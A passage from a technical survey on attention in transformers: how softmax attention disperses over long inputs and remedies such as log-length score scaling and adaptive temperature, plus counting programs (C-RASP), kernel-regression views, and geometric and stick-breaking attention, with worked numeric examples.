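| Softmax with a fixed temperature | Lower the temperature as $n$ grows | Helps only if the match leads by enough |
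| Parameters that do not depend on $n$ | Round intermediate results | The network that does the rounding has to grow with $n$ |
| Position-wise steps that enlarge differences only by a fixed factor | Layer normalisation, which rescales each vector to a standard size | The version in actual software satisfies the assumption again |
| Bounded positional encodings | Encodings that grow with position or length | Long inputs contain values larger than any in training |

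Layer normalisation with no added constant turns $(s, -s, 0, \dots)$ into the same vector for every positive $s$, so it restores a signal that has almost vanished. But implementations add a constant such as 0.00001 to avoid dividing by zero, and a sufficiently small $s$ then stays small.

A model can still answer correctly when the effect on its output is small. The parity transformer with hand-set weights from the previous section (Chiang and Cholak, 2022, *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*) is correct at every length, and its implementation made no errors on strings of up to 1,000 symbols. But at $n = 1{,}000$ the number that determines whether the answer is odd or even is less than 0.000002 away from zero, so the model gives each answer a probability of almost exactly one half. According to Yang and colleagues, the practical problem arises when such parts are combined.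 If one layer represents true and false with values that differ by $1/n$, a layer that expects a clear 0 or 1 can't use them.

Hahn also stresses that the result concerns inputs of unlimited length. For any maximum length, there is a transformer that answers perfectly up to that length, though a higher maximum may require more layers, more heads or larger weights.

### Multiplying scores by the logarithm of the length

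Chiang and Cholak saw the lemma's effect in practice when they trained small transformers on FIRST, the task in which the first symbol decides the answer. They trained on strings of 10, 30, 100 or 300 symbols and tested on strings of 1,000. None of the models generalised perfectly, and those trained on 10 symbols did little better than guessing.

To explain this, they describe a simple head that takes a weighted vote over the symbols' values. The first symbol has weight $e^g$ because its score is higher by $g$, and every other symbol has weight 1. The head is right on every string of length $n$ only if the first symbol's weight exceeds the total weight of the others, which requires $g > \log(n-1)$. For strings of length 10, a weight slightly above 9 is enough. On random strings of length 1,000, the same head would be right only about 61% of the time.

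Li and Cotterell's transformers, by contrast, learned FIRST almost perfectly. They used causal masking and no positional encodings, whereas Chiang and Cholak's had positional encodings and let every position attend to the whole string. Causal masking may make the task easier, since early positions attend to few others and can pass on the first symbol, but neither experiment tests this.

Chiang and Cholak's remedy is to multiply all scores by $\log n$ before the softmax, which amounts to a temperature of $1/\log n$. A match that led by $g$ before the multiplication now gets the weight

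$$\alpha = \frac{e^{g \log n}}{e^{g \log n} + n - 1} = \frac{n^g}{n^g + n - 1}$$

The match's numerator grows as a power of $n$, in competition with a denominator that grows in proportion to $n$. The result depends on whether $g$ exceeds 1:

| | 16 positions | 1,000 positions | 1,000,000 positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax, lead 5.69 | 0.95 | 0.23 | 0.0003 |
| Scores times $\log n$, lead 0.8 | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
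| Scores times $\log n$, lead 1 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Scores times $\log n$, lead 1.2 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| Scores times $\log n$, lead 2 | 0.94 | 0.999 | 1.00 |

With a lead below 1, the weight still goes to zero, but more slowly. With a lead of exactly 1, it approaches one half, which is enough for FIRST because the first symbol then has an unnormalized weight of $n$ against a total of $n-1$ for the others. Matches with equal scores still share the weight equally, so the rule doesn't help a head that returns 3.34 when it should retrieve the latest x.

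With this change, Chiang and Cholak's transformers learned FIRST perfectly from every training length. The effect was much smaller on a real task, English-to-Vietnamese translation. When Chiang and Cholak trained models on sentences of up to 20 tokens and tested them on longer ones, the scaling raised BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality, from 11.4 to 12.4. When training and test sentences had the same mix of lengths, models with and without the scaling both scored about 32.5. Part of the gap between 12.4 and 32.5 comes from the smaller training set of short sentences, but the one-point gain suggests that dispersion caused only a small part of the models' difficulty with long sentences.

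Nakanishi (2025), in *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention*, multiplies attention scores by $s \log n$, where $s$ is learned separately for each head. A match then ends up with nearly all the weight if it leads all other positions by more than $1/s$, instead of 1. A head whose scores all lie within $1/s$ of each other still spreads its weight over the whole input. The same head can therefore select on some inputs and average on others.

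An experiment supports using a logarithm. Nakanishi trained a 162-million-parameter model that learned a separate multiplier for each length from 1 to 1,024. After training, the multipliers closely followed a logarithmic curve.

Nakanishi then trained versions with ordinary softmax and with Scalable-Softmax on sequences of 1,024 tokens and tested them on up to 20,000. Scalable-Softmax kept the prediction error low up to about ten times the training length, while the ordinary model's error rose markedly. However, he also changed the frequencies of the rotary encoding before the test, without retraining. This alone made the ordinary model worse at short lengths, so some of Scalable-Softmax's advantage may come from robustness to the new frequencies rather than from sharper attention.

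The benefit of Scalable-Softmax also depends on when a model starts using it. A model that switched to it for the last 25,000 of 200,000 training steps performed almost as well as one that had used it throughout. Switching after training worked less well and caused problems on shorter inputs.

A result from 2026 shows that sharpening can nevertheless help without any retraining. In speculative decoding, a small draft model proposes several tokens and a large model checks them all at once, which saves time whenever the large model accepts the proposals. Park, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *SHARPDRAFT*, found that acceptance declines over long outputs and that the draft model's attention spreads out at the same time. They separate two influences on the total weight $p$ of the $k$ top-scoring positions:

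$$\log \frac{p}{1-p} = F - \log \frac{n-k}{k}$$

Here $F$ measures how far the top positions outscore the other positions. If $F$ stays the same, doubling the number of other positions halves the odds $p/(1-p)$.

To compensate, Park and colleagues multiply the draft model's queries by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of competitors, up to about 1.65. For a draft model trained on at most 3,072 tokens and paired with Qwen3-8B, this raised the average speed from 1.49 to 2.68 times that of the large model working alone. It beat methods that keep retraining the draft model while it runs. With EAGLE 3.1, another draft model, the speed rose only from 2.58 to 2.73 times. They caution that their equation doesn't prove that the number of competitors causes the decline, since the content and positions of the tokens also change as a text grows.

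A single multiplier for all queries can still be too crude. *TabICLv2* (Qu, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) describes a transformer that makes predictions from tables. The model multiplies each component of a query by a learned function of $\log n$, where $n$ is the number of known rows, and by a second factor between 0 and 2 that depends on the query itself. In a small test where it had to rely on one relevant row among up to 15,000 irrelevant ones, the model stayed at 100% accuracy. A version with plain Scalable-Softmax got substantially worse at the largest sizes, and a version with ordinary softmax failed.

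### Finding one document among ten thousand

Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence about very long inputs in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* They trained a model with 0.6 billion parameters to read a collection of documents and a question, and to output the four-digit code of the document that answers it. They trained it on collections of 256 documents and tested it on collections of up to 10,000, or about a million tokens, which included many documents chosen because they resemble the right one.

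On questions from MS MARCO, a standard search dataset, the model's first answer was right 95.8% of the time with 500 documents, 43.8% with 2,500 and 0.2% with 10,000. The researchers examined the layer where the model settles on the first digit. As the collection grew, the right document's share of that layer's attention output fell from 0.91 to 0.01. The output as a whole shrank by only 36%, because a blend of wrong documents replaced the right one, and later layers received that blend instead.

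Multiplying scores by $s \log n$, where $n$ is the number of documents, raised accuracy at 10,000 documents from 0.2% to about 17%. A conventional search system of the same size, which compares one vector per document with the question, got 20.2%. On HotpotQA, another dataset, the scaling raised accuracy from 0.5% to 56.8%, compared with 79.5% for the conventional system. These large gains confirm that dispersion caused much of the collapse.

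The scaling raised the right document's share of the weight in that layer from 0.18% to 1.9%, so the attention was still far from sharp. Another change worked better on HotpotQA: midway through the network, the model kept only the 256 documents with the highest scores and ignored the rest in later layers. This reached 78.5% on HotpotQA and 18.8% on MS MARCO.

Part of the problem was that the right document often didn't get the highest score when there were many documents. With 500 documents, at least one head in the layer scored the right document highest for 98% of questions. This fell to 33% with 5,000 documents and 8% with 10,000, since more documents mean more chances for one to outscore the right one. Sharpening fixed scores by scaling them widens the differences between them but can't change which document scores highest, though training with the scaling may lead to better scores. On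 LIMIT, a test that requires an unfamiliar kind of matching, the model with scaling fell from 50.1% with 46 documents to 1.3% with 10,000.

Gollapudi and colleagues also tried Gemini-3-flash, a general-purpose Google model, on the MS MARCO test. Its accuracy fell from 95.0% with 500 documents to 16.2% with 10,000. The decline looks similar but may have a different cause, and nobody outside Google can inspect the model's attention weights to check.

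### Adaptive temperature, and why zero can be too low

The $\log n$ rule depends only on the length of the input. Veličković and colleagues instead adjust the temperature to how spread out the weights already are. Their method computes the weights once and measures their entropy, a number that is zero when one position has all the weight and rises as the weight spreads. A fitted formula converts the entropy into a temperature of at most 1, and the head then recomputes the weights at that temperature.

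This raised the accuracy of the trained network that finds a maximum from 53.8% to 57.7% with 1,024 items and from 12.4% to 14.0% with 16,384. Accuracy with 16 items did not change. The improvements were statistically significant over ten runs but recovered only a small part of the lost accuracy.

Setting the temperature to zero would prevent dispersion and, for a trained model, require no new parameters. But a trained head doesn't always give the right item the highest score. Lowering the temperature helps when it does, and hurts when the right item scores just below a wrong one. Suppose the right item scores 4.0, a wrong one scores 4.1, and there are no other items. At temperature 0, the right item gets no weight. At temperature 1, it gets 48%, and a later layer may be able to recover the answer from the mixture.

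According to Veličković and colleagues, the way heads become sharp in training adds to this risk. Sharp heads need a wide spread of scores, which requires large numbers, and these encourage overfitting, or fitting accidental features of the training data. On unfamiliar inputs, an overfitted head is more likely to give a wrong item the top score. They therefore fitted their formula on cases where the right item did not have the highest score, and chose the temperature that gave the right item the most weight.

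Some heads also need to attend to more than one position. The researchers tested Gemma 2B on CLRS-Text, a set of thirty tasks that require a model to carry out a standard algorithm on text inputs. Many of the numbers in these tasks take up several tokens, so a head that reads a number has to spread its weight over all of them. Adding adaptive temperature to a trained model did not work well. When the researchers also used it during fine-tuning, so that the model could adapt its queries and keys, the model beat the ordinary version on nearly all thirty tasks. The exceptions included heapsort and bubble sort, whose inputs are especially long. The researchers call the method ad hoc and point out that their theorem still applies to it.

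### When soft attention can imitate hard attention

The experiments don't show how much sharpening would be enough in principle. Yang and colleagues give conditions under which soft attention provably produces almost the same output as hard attention.

The conditions depend on the gap, the difference between the highest score and the next distinct one. Write $\gamma$ for the smallest gap that occurs on inputs of length $n$. It is never zero, because there are only finitely many inputs of each length. A position below the top gets at most $e^{-\gamma/\tau}$ times the weight of a top position, so all such positions together get at most

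$$n\,e^{-\gamma/\tau}$$

This bound is small only when the temperature is well below $\gamma/\log n$. With a gap of 1, a temperature of $1/\log n$ gives a bound of 1, which guarantees nothing, while half that temperature gives a bound of $1/n$. The $\log n$ rule has the same threshold.

In a network with several layers, a low temperature also has a cost. Each layer receives slightly wrong vectors from the one before, which lead to slightly wrong scores, and dividing by a small temperature magnifies these errors. The theorem of Yang and colleagues accounts for both effects. A soft-attention transformer can imitate any average-hard one, with the same parameters, if the inverse of its temperature grows in proportion to

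$$\frac{1}{\gamma}\,\log\frac{n\,x_{\max}}{\gamma}$$

where $x_{\max}$ is the largest number in the input vectors, or 1 if that is greater. The constant of proportionality grows exponentially with the number of layers. In the constructions that theorists have published, the gap typically shrinks like $1/n$, $1/n^2$ or $1/n^3$, so the temperature has to fall faster still.

Imitating average-hard attention still leaves ties as averages. Returning the latest match again takes a small term that increases with position. If matches score at least 1 above everything else, one can replace each score $s_j$ by

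$$\hat{s}_j = 2cn\left(s_j + \frac{j}{2n}\right)$$

The positional term $j/(2n)$ never exceeds one half, so a non-match can't score higher than a match. Multiplying the scores by $2cn$ then puts the latest match ahead of every other position by at least $c$ per step of distance. The output differs from the rightmost-hard attention output by at most $4e^{-c}$ times the largest value. With $c = 3$, the error is below 0.2 for truth values of 0 and 1, and a feed-forward network can remove it by rounding.

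For "x=3, y=7, x=5, z=1, x=2, x?", let matches score 1 and the others 0. With five positions and $c = 3$, the multiplier is 30:

| | x=3 | y=7 | x=5 | z=1 | x=2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original score | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| With positional term | 1.1 | 0.2 | 1.3 | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| Times 30 | 33 | 6 | 39 | 12 | 45 |
| Attention weight | 0.000006 | under $10^{-14}$ | 0.002 | under $10^{-14}$ | 0.998 |

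The output is 2.007, so soft attention returns the latest value almost exactly. A query about y still returns 7.

Yang and colleagues use this device to prove that soft attention can imitate every masked unique-hard transformer if the temperature falls like $1/n$, or if the positional encodings grow with $n$. Under either condition, soft attention can therefore recognise all star-free languages and retrieve the latest value of a changing variable. Trained models make errors on this retrieval task in later experiments with "flip-flop" sequences. The result is consistent with the limits proved for soft attention at fixed precision, because those proofs allow neither positional encodings nor numbers of growing precision. A similar construction works for models that generate text from left to right without knowing the final length. It uses the term $-1/j$ and a multiplier that grows with the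 square of the position.

Scaling by $\log n$ is far too weak to break ties in this way. The positional terms of $n$ positions must fit within a gap of 1, so neighbouring positions differ by something on the order of $1/n$. At 4,000 positions, neighbours differ by $1/8{,}000$. Multiplying by $\log n$, which is 8.3, raises this difference only to 0.001, so they get practically the same weight. The construction multiplies scores by 24,000 at this length and produces scores of up to 36,000, whereas the widest spread in Gemma 7B was about 33. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format widely used for large models, neighbouring numbers of that size are 256 apart, so the difference of 3 between adjacent matches would be lost to rounding.

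## Tasks that need an average over all matches

Some questions can't be answered from a single position. For example, counting whether a film review contains more positive words than negative ones requires all of those words, and a head that attends only to the latest one discards the rest. Spreading attention over every match is the right choice for such tasks.

### Deciding a majority with one head

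The standard test case is majority, the task of deciding whether a string contains more 1s than 0s. One head and a feed-forward network are enough. If the query and key matrices are zero, all scores are equal and softmax gives each of the $n$ positions a weight of $1/n$. With a value of 1 at every 1 and 0 at every 0, the output is the fraction of 1s:

$$\text{output} = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \frac{1}{n}\, v_j = \frac{\text{number of 1s}}{n}$$

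On the input 10110, the head returns 0.6, and the feed-forward network only has to check whether this exceeds one half. Dispersion does no harm because $1/n$ is the correct weight for each position. Because all scores are equal, temperature has no effect, and average-hard attention gives the same output.

Close votes get harder to decide as strings get longer. With 501 1s among 1,001 symbols, the fraction of 1s is 0.5005, so the network has to detect a difference of 0.0005 from one half. Few long strings are that close, since the fraction in random strings of this length has a standard deviation of about 0.016. Changing one symbol changes the majority only when the vote is nearly tied, but it always changes the parity. Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues (2025), in *The Counting Power of Transformers*, list this difference in sensitivity among the explanations for why transformers learn majority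 easily but not parity.

A head that reads one position returns a single 0 or 1. If it scores 1s above 0s, its output shows whether the string contains a 1, but that output is the same for 10000 and 11110. Extra heads and layers let a model combine more positions, up to the fixed limit of $(H+1)^L$. That limit alone doesn't prove that the model can't do tasks that need an average, because the positions it reads can depend on the whole string.

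Hao, Angluin and Frank (2022) proved in *Formal Language Recognition by Hard Attention Transformers* that Boolean circuits (networks of AND, OR and NOT gates) of constant depth and polynomial size can recognise every language that a unique-hard transformer recognises. A 1984 result shows that such circuits can't decide majority, so unique-hard transformers can't either. The proof uses the fact that each vector in the transformer depends on the symbols at a bounded number of positions. It therefore has only polynomially many possible values on inputs of length $n$, and a shallow circuit can check them all. The proof allows any positional encoding and any position-wise computation, so a larger feed-forward network wouldn't help.

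Average-hard attention, by contrast, recognises majority. It can also do everything that unique-hard attention can, which Hao and colleagues show by adding a small positional term to each score, much like the one for finding the latest match, so that no ties are left to average. Average-hard attention is therefore strictly more powerful, although Jerad and colleagues point out that this advantage disappears at fixed precision.

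### Programs built from counts

Yang and Chiang (2024), in *Counting Like Transformers*, worked out what softmax transformers with causal masking can do by combining such heads. In their programming language, C-RASP, the only operation that uses information from other positions counts how many positions, up to and including the current one, meet some condition. A program can add, subtract and compare counts, combine the resulting true or false values, and use these as conditions for further counting.

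They also wrote the language as an equivalent temporal logic. Every formula of this logic compiles into a softmax transformer that is correct on inputs of any length. The transformer uses no positional encodings and has at most one layer per level of nested counting.

Checking brackets takes two levels. A string of brackets is balanced if it has equally many opening and closing brackets and no prefix has more closing than opening ones. On the unbalanced string "())(", the counts are:

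| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | ( | ) | ) | ( |
| Opening brackets so far | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Closing brackets so far | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| More closing than opening? | no | no | yes | no |
| Violations so far | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The first layer counts the brackets and compares the two counts, and the second layer counts the violations. The two counts are equal at the end, but the program rejects the string because of the violation at position 3.

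Because attention averages, a head at position $i$ returns a count divided by $i+1$, where the extra 1 comes from a marker at the start of the string. At position 3, the outputs are 1/4 for opening brackets and 2/4 for closing ones. Both counts have the same divisor, so they can still be compared. But at position 1,000, counts that differ by one give outputs that differ by about 0.001. The construction uses layer normalisation to turn such small differences into clear truth values. In real software, this works only if the differences are above a certain size.

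Counting is a separate ability from retrieving the latest match. The language of balanced brackets isn't star-free, so a model can't recognise it with latest-match lookups alone, however many layers the model has. Conversely, Yang and Chiang suspect that C-RASP can't test whether a string contains two a's in a row, which a rightmost-hard head can do by reading the previous position. Yang and colleagues similarly divide a richer logic, which average-hard transformers can carry out, into parts that read neighbouring positions, break ties and compare counts. The tie-breaking part is needed to retrieve the latest value of a variable, and the counting part is needed for majority.

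Whether C-RASP captures everything a softmax transformer can do depends on how the transformer rounds its numbers. In *Knee-Deep in C-RASP*, Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang (2025) proved that C-RASP is exactly equivalent to transformers that have no positional encodings and round everything except the sums inside attention to fixed precision. The equivalence preserves depth, so a transformer with $k$ layers corresponds to programs that nest counting $k$ levels deep.

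They used this to prove that each additional layer lets transformers recognise new languages. Their examples are strings with a fixed number of alternating blocks of a's and b's, such as aaabba, which has three blocks. In theory, $k$ layers can recognise $k+2$ blocks but not $k+3$. Trained transformers came close to this prediction. With two layers, accuracy was 100% on four blocks and 51% on five, and with four layers it was 100% on six blocks and 49% on seven. The fit was worse for the deepest models. Ten layers should be enough for twelve blocks, but the trained model reached only 62% accuracy.

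C-RASP can add counts but not multiply them. Sälzer and colleagues proved that softmax transformers can do both using only uniform attention. To multiply, one head first computes the fraction $p$ of a's. A feed-forward network then writes $p$ at every b and 0 everywhere else, and a second head averages these numbers to get $p$ times the fraction of b's. Repeating the step produces higher powers, so a transformer can test any polynomial inequality between counts.

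To test whether transformers learn such solutions in training, Sälzer and colleagues trained small ones to decide whether the number of b's is at most the $k$-th power of the number of a's, for $k$ from 1 to 5. The best models reached about 99% accuracy on strings of up to 500 symbols, the lengths used in training, and 94% to 97% on strings of 501 to 1,000 symbols. C-RASP can express only the case $k=1$, so they conclude that it cannot express some tasks that transformers can learn. The accuracies are weaker evidence that the models learned the polynomials. For $k=2$ and 500 symbols, the answer changes at about 22 a's, so a threshold on the number of a's might do well on many strings.

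### Which counting tasks carry over to longer inputs

Even when a counting program exists, training on short strings may not find it. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) proves that an idealised learner finds a general solution for every task in an extended version of C-RASP. Among the transformers that fit all inputs up to length $n/2$ exactly, this learner chooses one that is nearly the simplest, by a measure that includes the number of layers and heads, the precision and the size of the weights. Once $n$ is large enough, its choice is also correct up to length $n$. The theorem assumes that scores are multiplied by the logarithm of the length. It doesn't apply to ordinary gradient descent or establish how large $n$ has to be.

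Parity restricted to strings with at most 50 a's is expressible in C-RASP, yet trained transformers fail to generalise on it. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation based on how many training strings are enough to identify the right program. For parity restricted to strings with at most $k$ a's, the paper's upper bound on this number grows exponentially with $k$. The bound grows only polynomially for checking that a string has more than $k$ a's, with or without the further condition that it has more a's than b's. Transformers generalised much better on these two tasks in the paper's experiments. Since the comparison is between upper bounds, it doesn't prove that restricted parity needs that much data.

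Other researchers have extended C-RASP. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (2025) adds relative positions, which lets a program restrict its count to positions in a chosen relation to the current one. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) describes C\*-RASP, whose guarantee covers vocabularies that grow with the inputs.

### Averaging over similar examples

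In counting, a position either matches or it doesn't. When positions match to different degrees, soft attention performs kernel regression, a statistical method for predicting a value from similar examples. Given examples with inputs $x_i$ and labels $y_i$, the Nadaraya–Watson estimator predicts the label of a new input $x$ as

$$\hat{y}(x) = \frac{\sum_i K(x, x_i)\, y_i}{\sum_i K(x, x_i)}$$

The kernel $K$ gives more weight to examples that are more similar to $x$. In attention, the keys stand for the inputs and the values for the labels. A dot product can be rewritten in terms of distance, since $q \cdot k = \tfrac{1}{2}(\|q\|^2 + \|k\|^2 - \|q-k\|^2)$. If all keys have the same length, the first two terms are the same for every position and cancel in the softmax, which leaves

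$$\alpha_j \propto \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|q-k_j\|^2}{2\tau\sqrt{d_k}}\right)$$

The attention weights follow a bell curve around the query, and the temperature $\tau$ sets its width. At a high temperature, the head averages the labels of all examples. As the temperature approaches zero, it copies the label of the most similar one. "Nearest" and "closest" mean closest in content, regardless of the example's position in the sequence.

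Collins, Parulekar and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning with Transformers*, investigated which width training selects. They studied a single head trained on many small regression problems, each consisting of noisy examples and one query. For two families of simple functions, they proved that the best width depends on the ratio

$$\frac{n L^2}{\sigma^2}$$

where $n$ is the number of examples, $L$ limits how steep the functions can be and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. A larger ratio makes the best window narrower. Noise favours averaging over more examples, while steep functions make distant examples misleading. At one extreme, if every function is constant, the best head averages all examples equally. At the other, if the label is constant within small regions and jumps between them, the best head reads only the nearest example.

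Training fixes this width in the head's weights, so it suits new tasks only if they are similar in steepness to the training tasks. Collins and colleagues tested heads on cosine functions. A head trained on linear functions of the same steepness did well, but heads trained on cosines ten times steeper or flatter did badly.

Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) studied the extreme case in which only the nearest example counts, in *One-Layer Transformer Provably Learns One-Nearest Neighbor In Context*. Their inputs are random points on a sphere with uncorrelated labels, and the target is the label of the point nearest to the query. Averaging doesn't help because the other labels carry no information about the right one. They proved that gradient descent can train a single softmax head to do this task with error approaching zero. As training proceeds, the head multiplies similarities by an ever larger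 factor, which has the same effect as lowering the temperature toward zero. The proof assumes a fixed value matrix and initial weights that keep the head from attending to the query itself.

The trained head also works on points from a different distribution, provided that the nearest example is clearly closer to the query than any example with a different label. Examples with the same label can be equally near, because averaging identical labels gives the same label. The three assignments to x are a problem only because their values differ.

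Some tasks need a vote among several neighbours, such as returning the majority label of the $K$ nearest examples. Wu and Cao (2026) proved in *One-Layer Transformers Provably Learn In-Context K-Nearest Neighbor Prediction* that a one-layer softmax transformer can't do this reliably in one step when $K$ is odd and at least 3 and there are at least $K+2$ examples. A fair vote gives equal weight to the nearest $K$ examples and none to the rest, but softmax weights fall off gradually with distance.

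The same layer can compute an equal average if it can generate $K-1$ intermediate vectors before the answer. At each step it sharply selects the nearest unused example, adds its label to a running total and marks the example as used. Wu and Cao also proved that gradient descent finds this procedure in a simplified training setup.

### Noise against drift

The order of the examples matters again when the quantity changes over time. Suppose a sensor reports a value with independent noise of variance $s$, and the value itself drifts by a random step of variance $t$ between readings. A head has to estimate the current value, and all readings match the query equally well. If it averages the last $m$ readings, its expected squared error is

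$$\frac{s}{m} + \frac{t\,(m-1)(2m-1)}{6m}$$

Averaging divides the noise variance by $m$, which gives the first term. The second term comes from drift that older readings don't include. The latest drift step is missing from $m-1$ of the $m$ readings, the step before that from $m-2$, and so on, so drift contributes $t\,(1^2 + 2^2 + \dots + (m-1)^2)/m^2$.

With $s=1$, the errors are:

| Readings averaged | No drift ($t=0$) | Slow drift ($t=0.1$) | Fast drift ($t=1$) |
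|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (latest only) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.525 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.338 | 1.125 |
| 8 | 0.125 | 0.344 | 2.313 |

Without drift, averaging more readings is always better. With fast drift, averaging four is worse than using the latest alone, but averaging two is better than either. The latest reading alone is better than every equal average only when $t$ is more than twice $s$.

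Unequal weights can reduce the error further. Suppose the head has a long series of readings and, as in the x example, a distance penalty that lowers the score by 1 per step. Each reading then gets 37% of the weight of the one after it. With $s=t=1$, the error is 0.62, compared with 0.75 for the best equal average.

Assignments in a program have no noise, so $s=0$. The latest value of x is then exactly right, and giving weight to older values can only add error.

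## Attention that favours the closest match

To return only the latest value of x, an attention head needs each match to reduce the weight left for matches farther from the query. Softmax doesn't do this because it compares all scores at once, regardless of their positions. Geometric attention and stick-breaking attention instead score each position independently, then assign weight from the nearest position outward.

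### Handing out the weight

A sigmoid first turns each score into a number between 0 and 1:

$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s_{ij}}}$$

This is the match probability of position $j$ for the query at position $i$. A score of 0 gives 0.5, a score of 2.94 gives 0.95, and a score of −3.89 gives 0.02. Match probabilities don't have to sum to one, so all three assignments to x can have a probability of 0.95.

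The head then starts with a weight of 1 and goes through the positions from nearest to farthest. Each position receives a fraction of the remaining weight equal to its match probability, and the rest is passed on to the farther positions. A position's weight is therefore its match probability times the product of $(1-p)$ over all closer positions, where $p$ is the match probability of each closer position.

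In "x=3, y=7, x=5, z=1, x=2, x?", let matches have a probability of 0.95 and the other positions 0.02. From nearest to farthest, the weights are:

| | x=2 | z=1 | x=5 | y=7 | x=3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match probability | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.95 |
| Weight still left | 1 | 0.05 | 0.049 | 0.0025 | 0.0024 |
| Attention weight | 0.95 | 0.001 | 0.047 | 0.00005 | 0.002 |

The output is 2.14, which is close enough for a later layer to round to 2. On the rearranged input "x=2, y=7, x=3, z=1, x=5, x?", the output is 4.90 and the right answer is 5. Softmax returned 3.34 for both inputs.

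Each weight is also the probability of stopping at that position if you toss a biased coin at each position, nearest first, and stop at the first success. Geometric attention is named after the geometric distribution, which gives the probability that the first success comes on a particular toss of a single coin, although here each position has its own coin. Raffel, Luong and colleagues (2017), in *Online and Linear-Time Attention by Enforcing Monotonic Alignments*, had already used such a process for speech recognition and translation. Their search runs from left to right and resumes where it last stopped, because a transcript follows the order of the recording. It therefore finds the next match rather than the most recent one.

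One can also compute the output in the opposite direction, from the oldest position to the newest. Start with a memory of 0 and, at each position $k$, replace a fraction $p_{ik}$ of it with that position's value:

$$\text{memory} \leftarrow (1-p_{ik})\,\text{memory} + p_{ik}\,v_k$$

In the example, x=3 sets the memory to 2.85, and y=7 raises it only to 2.93. Then x=5 overwrites most of it, giving 4.90. Next, z=1 lowers it to 4.82, and x=2 lowers it to 2.14. Tan, Courville and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Stick-Breaking Attention*, point out that this is the update rule of a simple recurrent network with one gate. A recurrent network keeps one memory for all later queries, but in attention the fractions depend on the query, so a query about y needs its own pass over the input.

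### Geometric attention looks both ways

Csordás and colleagues designed geometric attention for a model that sees the whole input at once, where the closest match can lie on either side of the query. Their formula is

$$\alpha_{ij} = p_{ij} \prod_{k \in \mathbb{S}_{ij}} (1 - p_{ik})$$

where $\mathbb{S}_{ij}$ contains all positions closer to $i$ than $j$ is, except $i$ itself. Ties in distance go to the right, so a query at position 4 of 6 visits positions 5, 3, 6, 2 and 1, in that order. The query's own position gets no weight, since it could otherwise be its own closest match.

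On the sequence "x=3, y=7, x=5, x?, z=1, x=2", neither unique-hard rule selected the 5 just before the query. With the same match probabilities as before, geometric attention gives that 5 a weight of 0.93 and outputs 4.78.

Distance alone doesn't tell a head which side to look on. Csordás and colleagues therefore add a directional term $D_{ij}$ to the score before the sigmoid:

$$s_{ij} = a\, q_i \cdot k_j + b\, D_{ij} + c$$

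The directional term takes one value for all positions to the right of the query and another for all positions to the left. The model computes both values from the vector at the query's position, so the same head can attend to the left for one token and to the right for another. The coefficients start at $a = 1/\sqrt{d_k}$, $b = 1$ and $c = 0$, and training adjusts them.

In "x=3, x?, x=5", the two matches are equally far from the query. The one on the right takes priority, so the output is 4.89. If the directional term lowers scores on the right by 6, the match probability of x=5 drops from 0.95 to 0.04 and the output becomes 2.95, close to the 3 on the left.

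Csordás and colleagues found this term crucial in practice. They argue that positional encodings can overfit to the range of positions in the training data, whereas a longer input contains no new directions. Their model, the Neural Data Router, combined geometric attention with a gate that lets a position skip a layer. It solved expressions nested more deeply than any in its training data.

### Stick-breaking attention looks back

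A language model sees only earlier positions, which makes the order simpler. Tan and colleagues use

$$\alpha_{ij} = p_{ij} \prod_{k=j+1}^{i-1} (1 - p_{ik}), \qquad j < i$$

and drop positional encodings altogether. The name comes from a process in statistics that breaks a piece off a stick of length 1, then a piece off what remains, and so on. As with the strict masking in the theorem about star-free languages, a position can't attend to itself.

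If every match probability is exactly 0 or 1, the latest match gets all the weight. Núñez-Molina, Gómez and Geffner (2025), in *From Next Token Prediction to (STRIPS) World Models*, use this to check plans. In their setting, an action can require certain facts to be true and can make facts true or false. For each fact, one head finds the latest earlier action that changed it. If that action made the fact false and the new action requires it, the head outputs 1, meaning the new action is not allowed. Unlike rightmost-hard attention, the construction never has to find a maximum.

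This difference makes the rule less sensitive to small changes in score. When x=2 scored 3.99 and the other assignments to x scored 4, rightmost-hard attention switched to x=5. The sigmoid turns both scores into about 0.98, so x=2 keeps about 98% of the weight.

However, the absolute values of the scores now matter, because the sigmoid, unlike softmax, is sensitive to an offset added to all scores, as Raffel and colleagues note. In the original example, matches scored 4 and everything else scored 0. A score of 0 gives a match probability of 0.5, so in a query about y, the three positions in front of y=7 together take 87.5% of the weight. The output is 2.74 instead of 7, whereas softmax returned 6.71 from the same scores. To avoid this, matches have to score well above 0 and non-matches well below it.

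### Finding where a phrase begins

The same product appeared earlier in a model of syntax. *Neural Language Modeling by Jointly Learning Syntax and Lexicon* (Shen, Lin and colleagues, 2017) describes a recurrent network meant to discover phrases without annotated parse trees. The model learns a number for each word, called the syntactic distance, which is large where a major phrase begins. For each new word, it searches backward for the closest word with a larger distance.

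Suppose the words of "the dog chased the cat" have distances 5, 1, 3, 2 and 1. The search from "chased", which has a distance of 3, passes over "dog" and stops at the first "the". The search from "cat", which has a distance of 1, stops immediately at the second "the".

Here a match marks a boundary, and the model uses the weight still left at each position (the second row of the first table) rather than the weight that position takes. The remaining weight stays near 1 back to the boundary and is near 0 behind it. The model multiplies ordinary softmax weights by this remaining weight, so "chased" can attend to all of "the dog", while "cat" can attend only to "the". In a version that reads characters, the distances tended to be large at spaces, so attention from a letter reached back no further than the last space.

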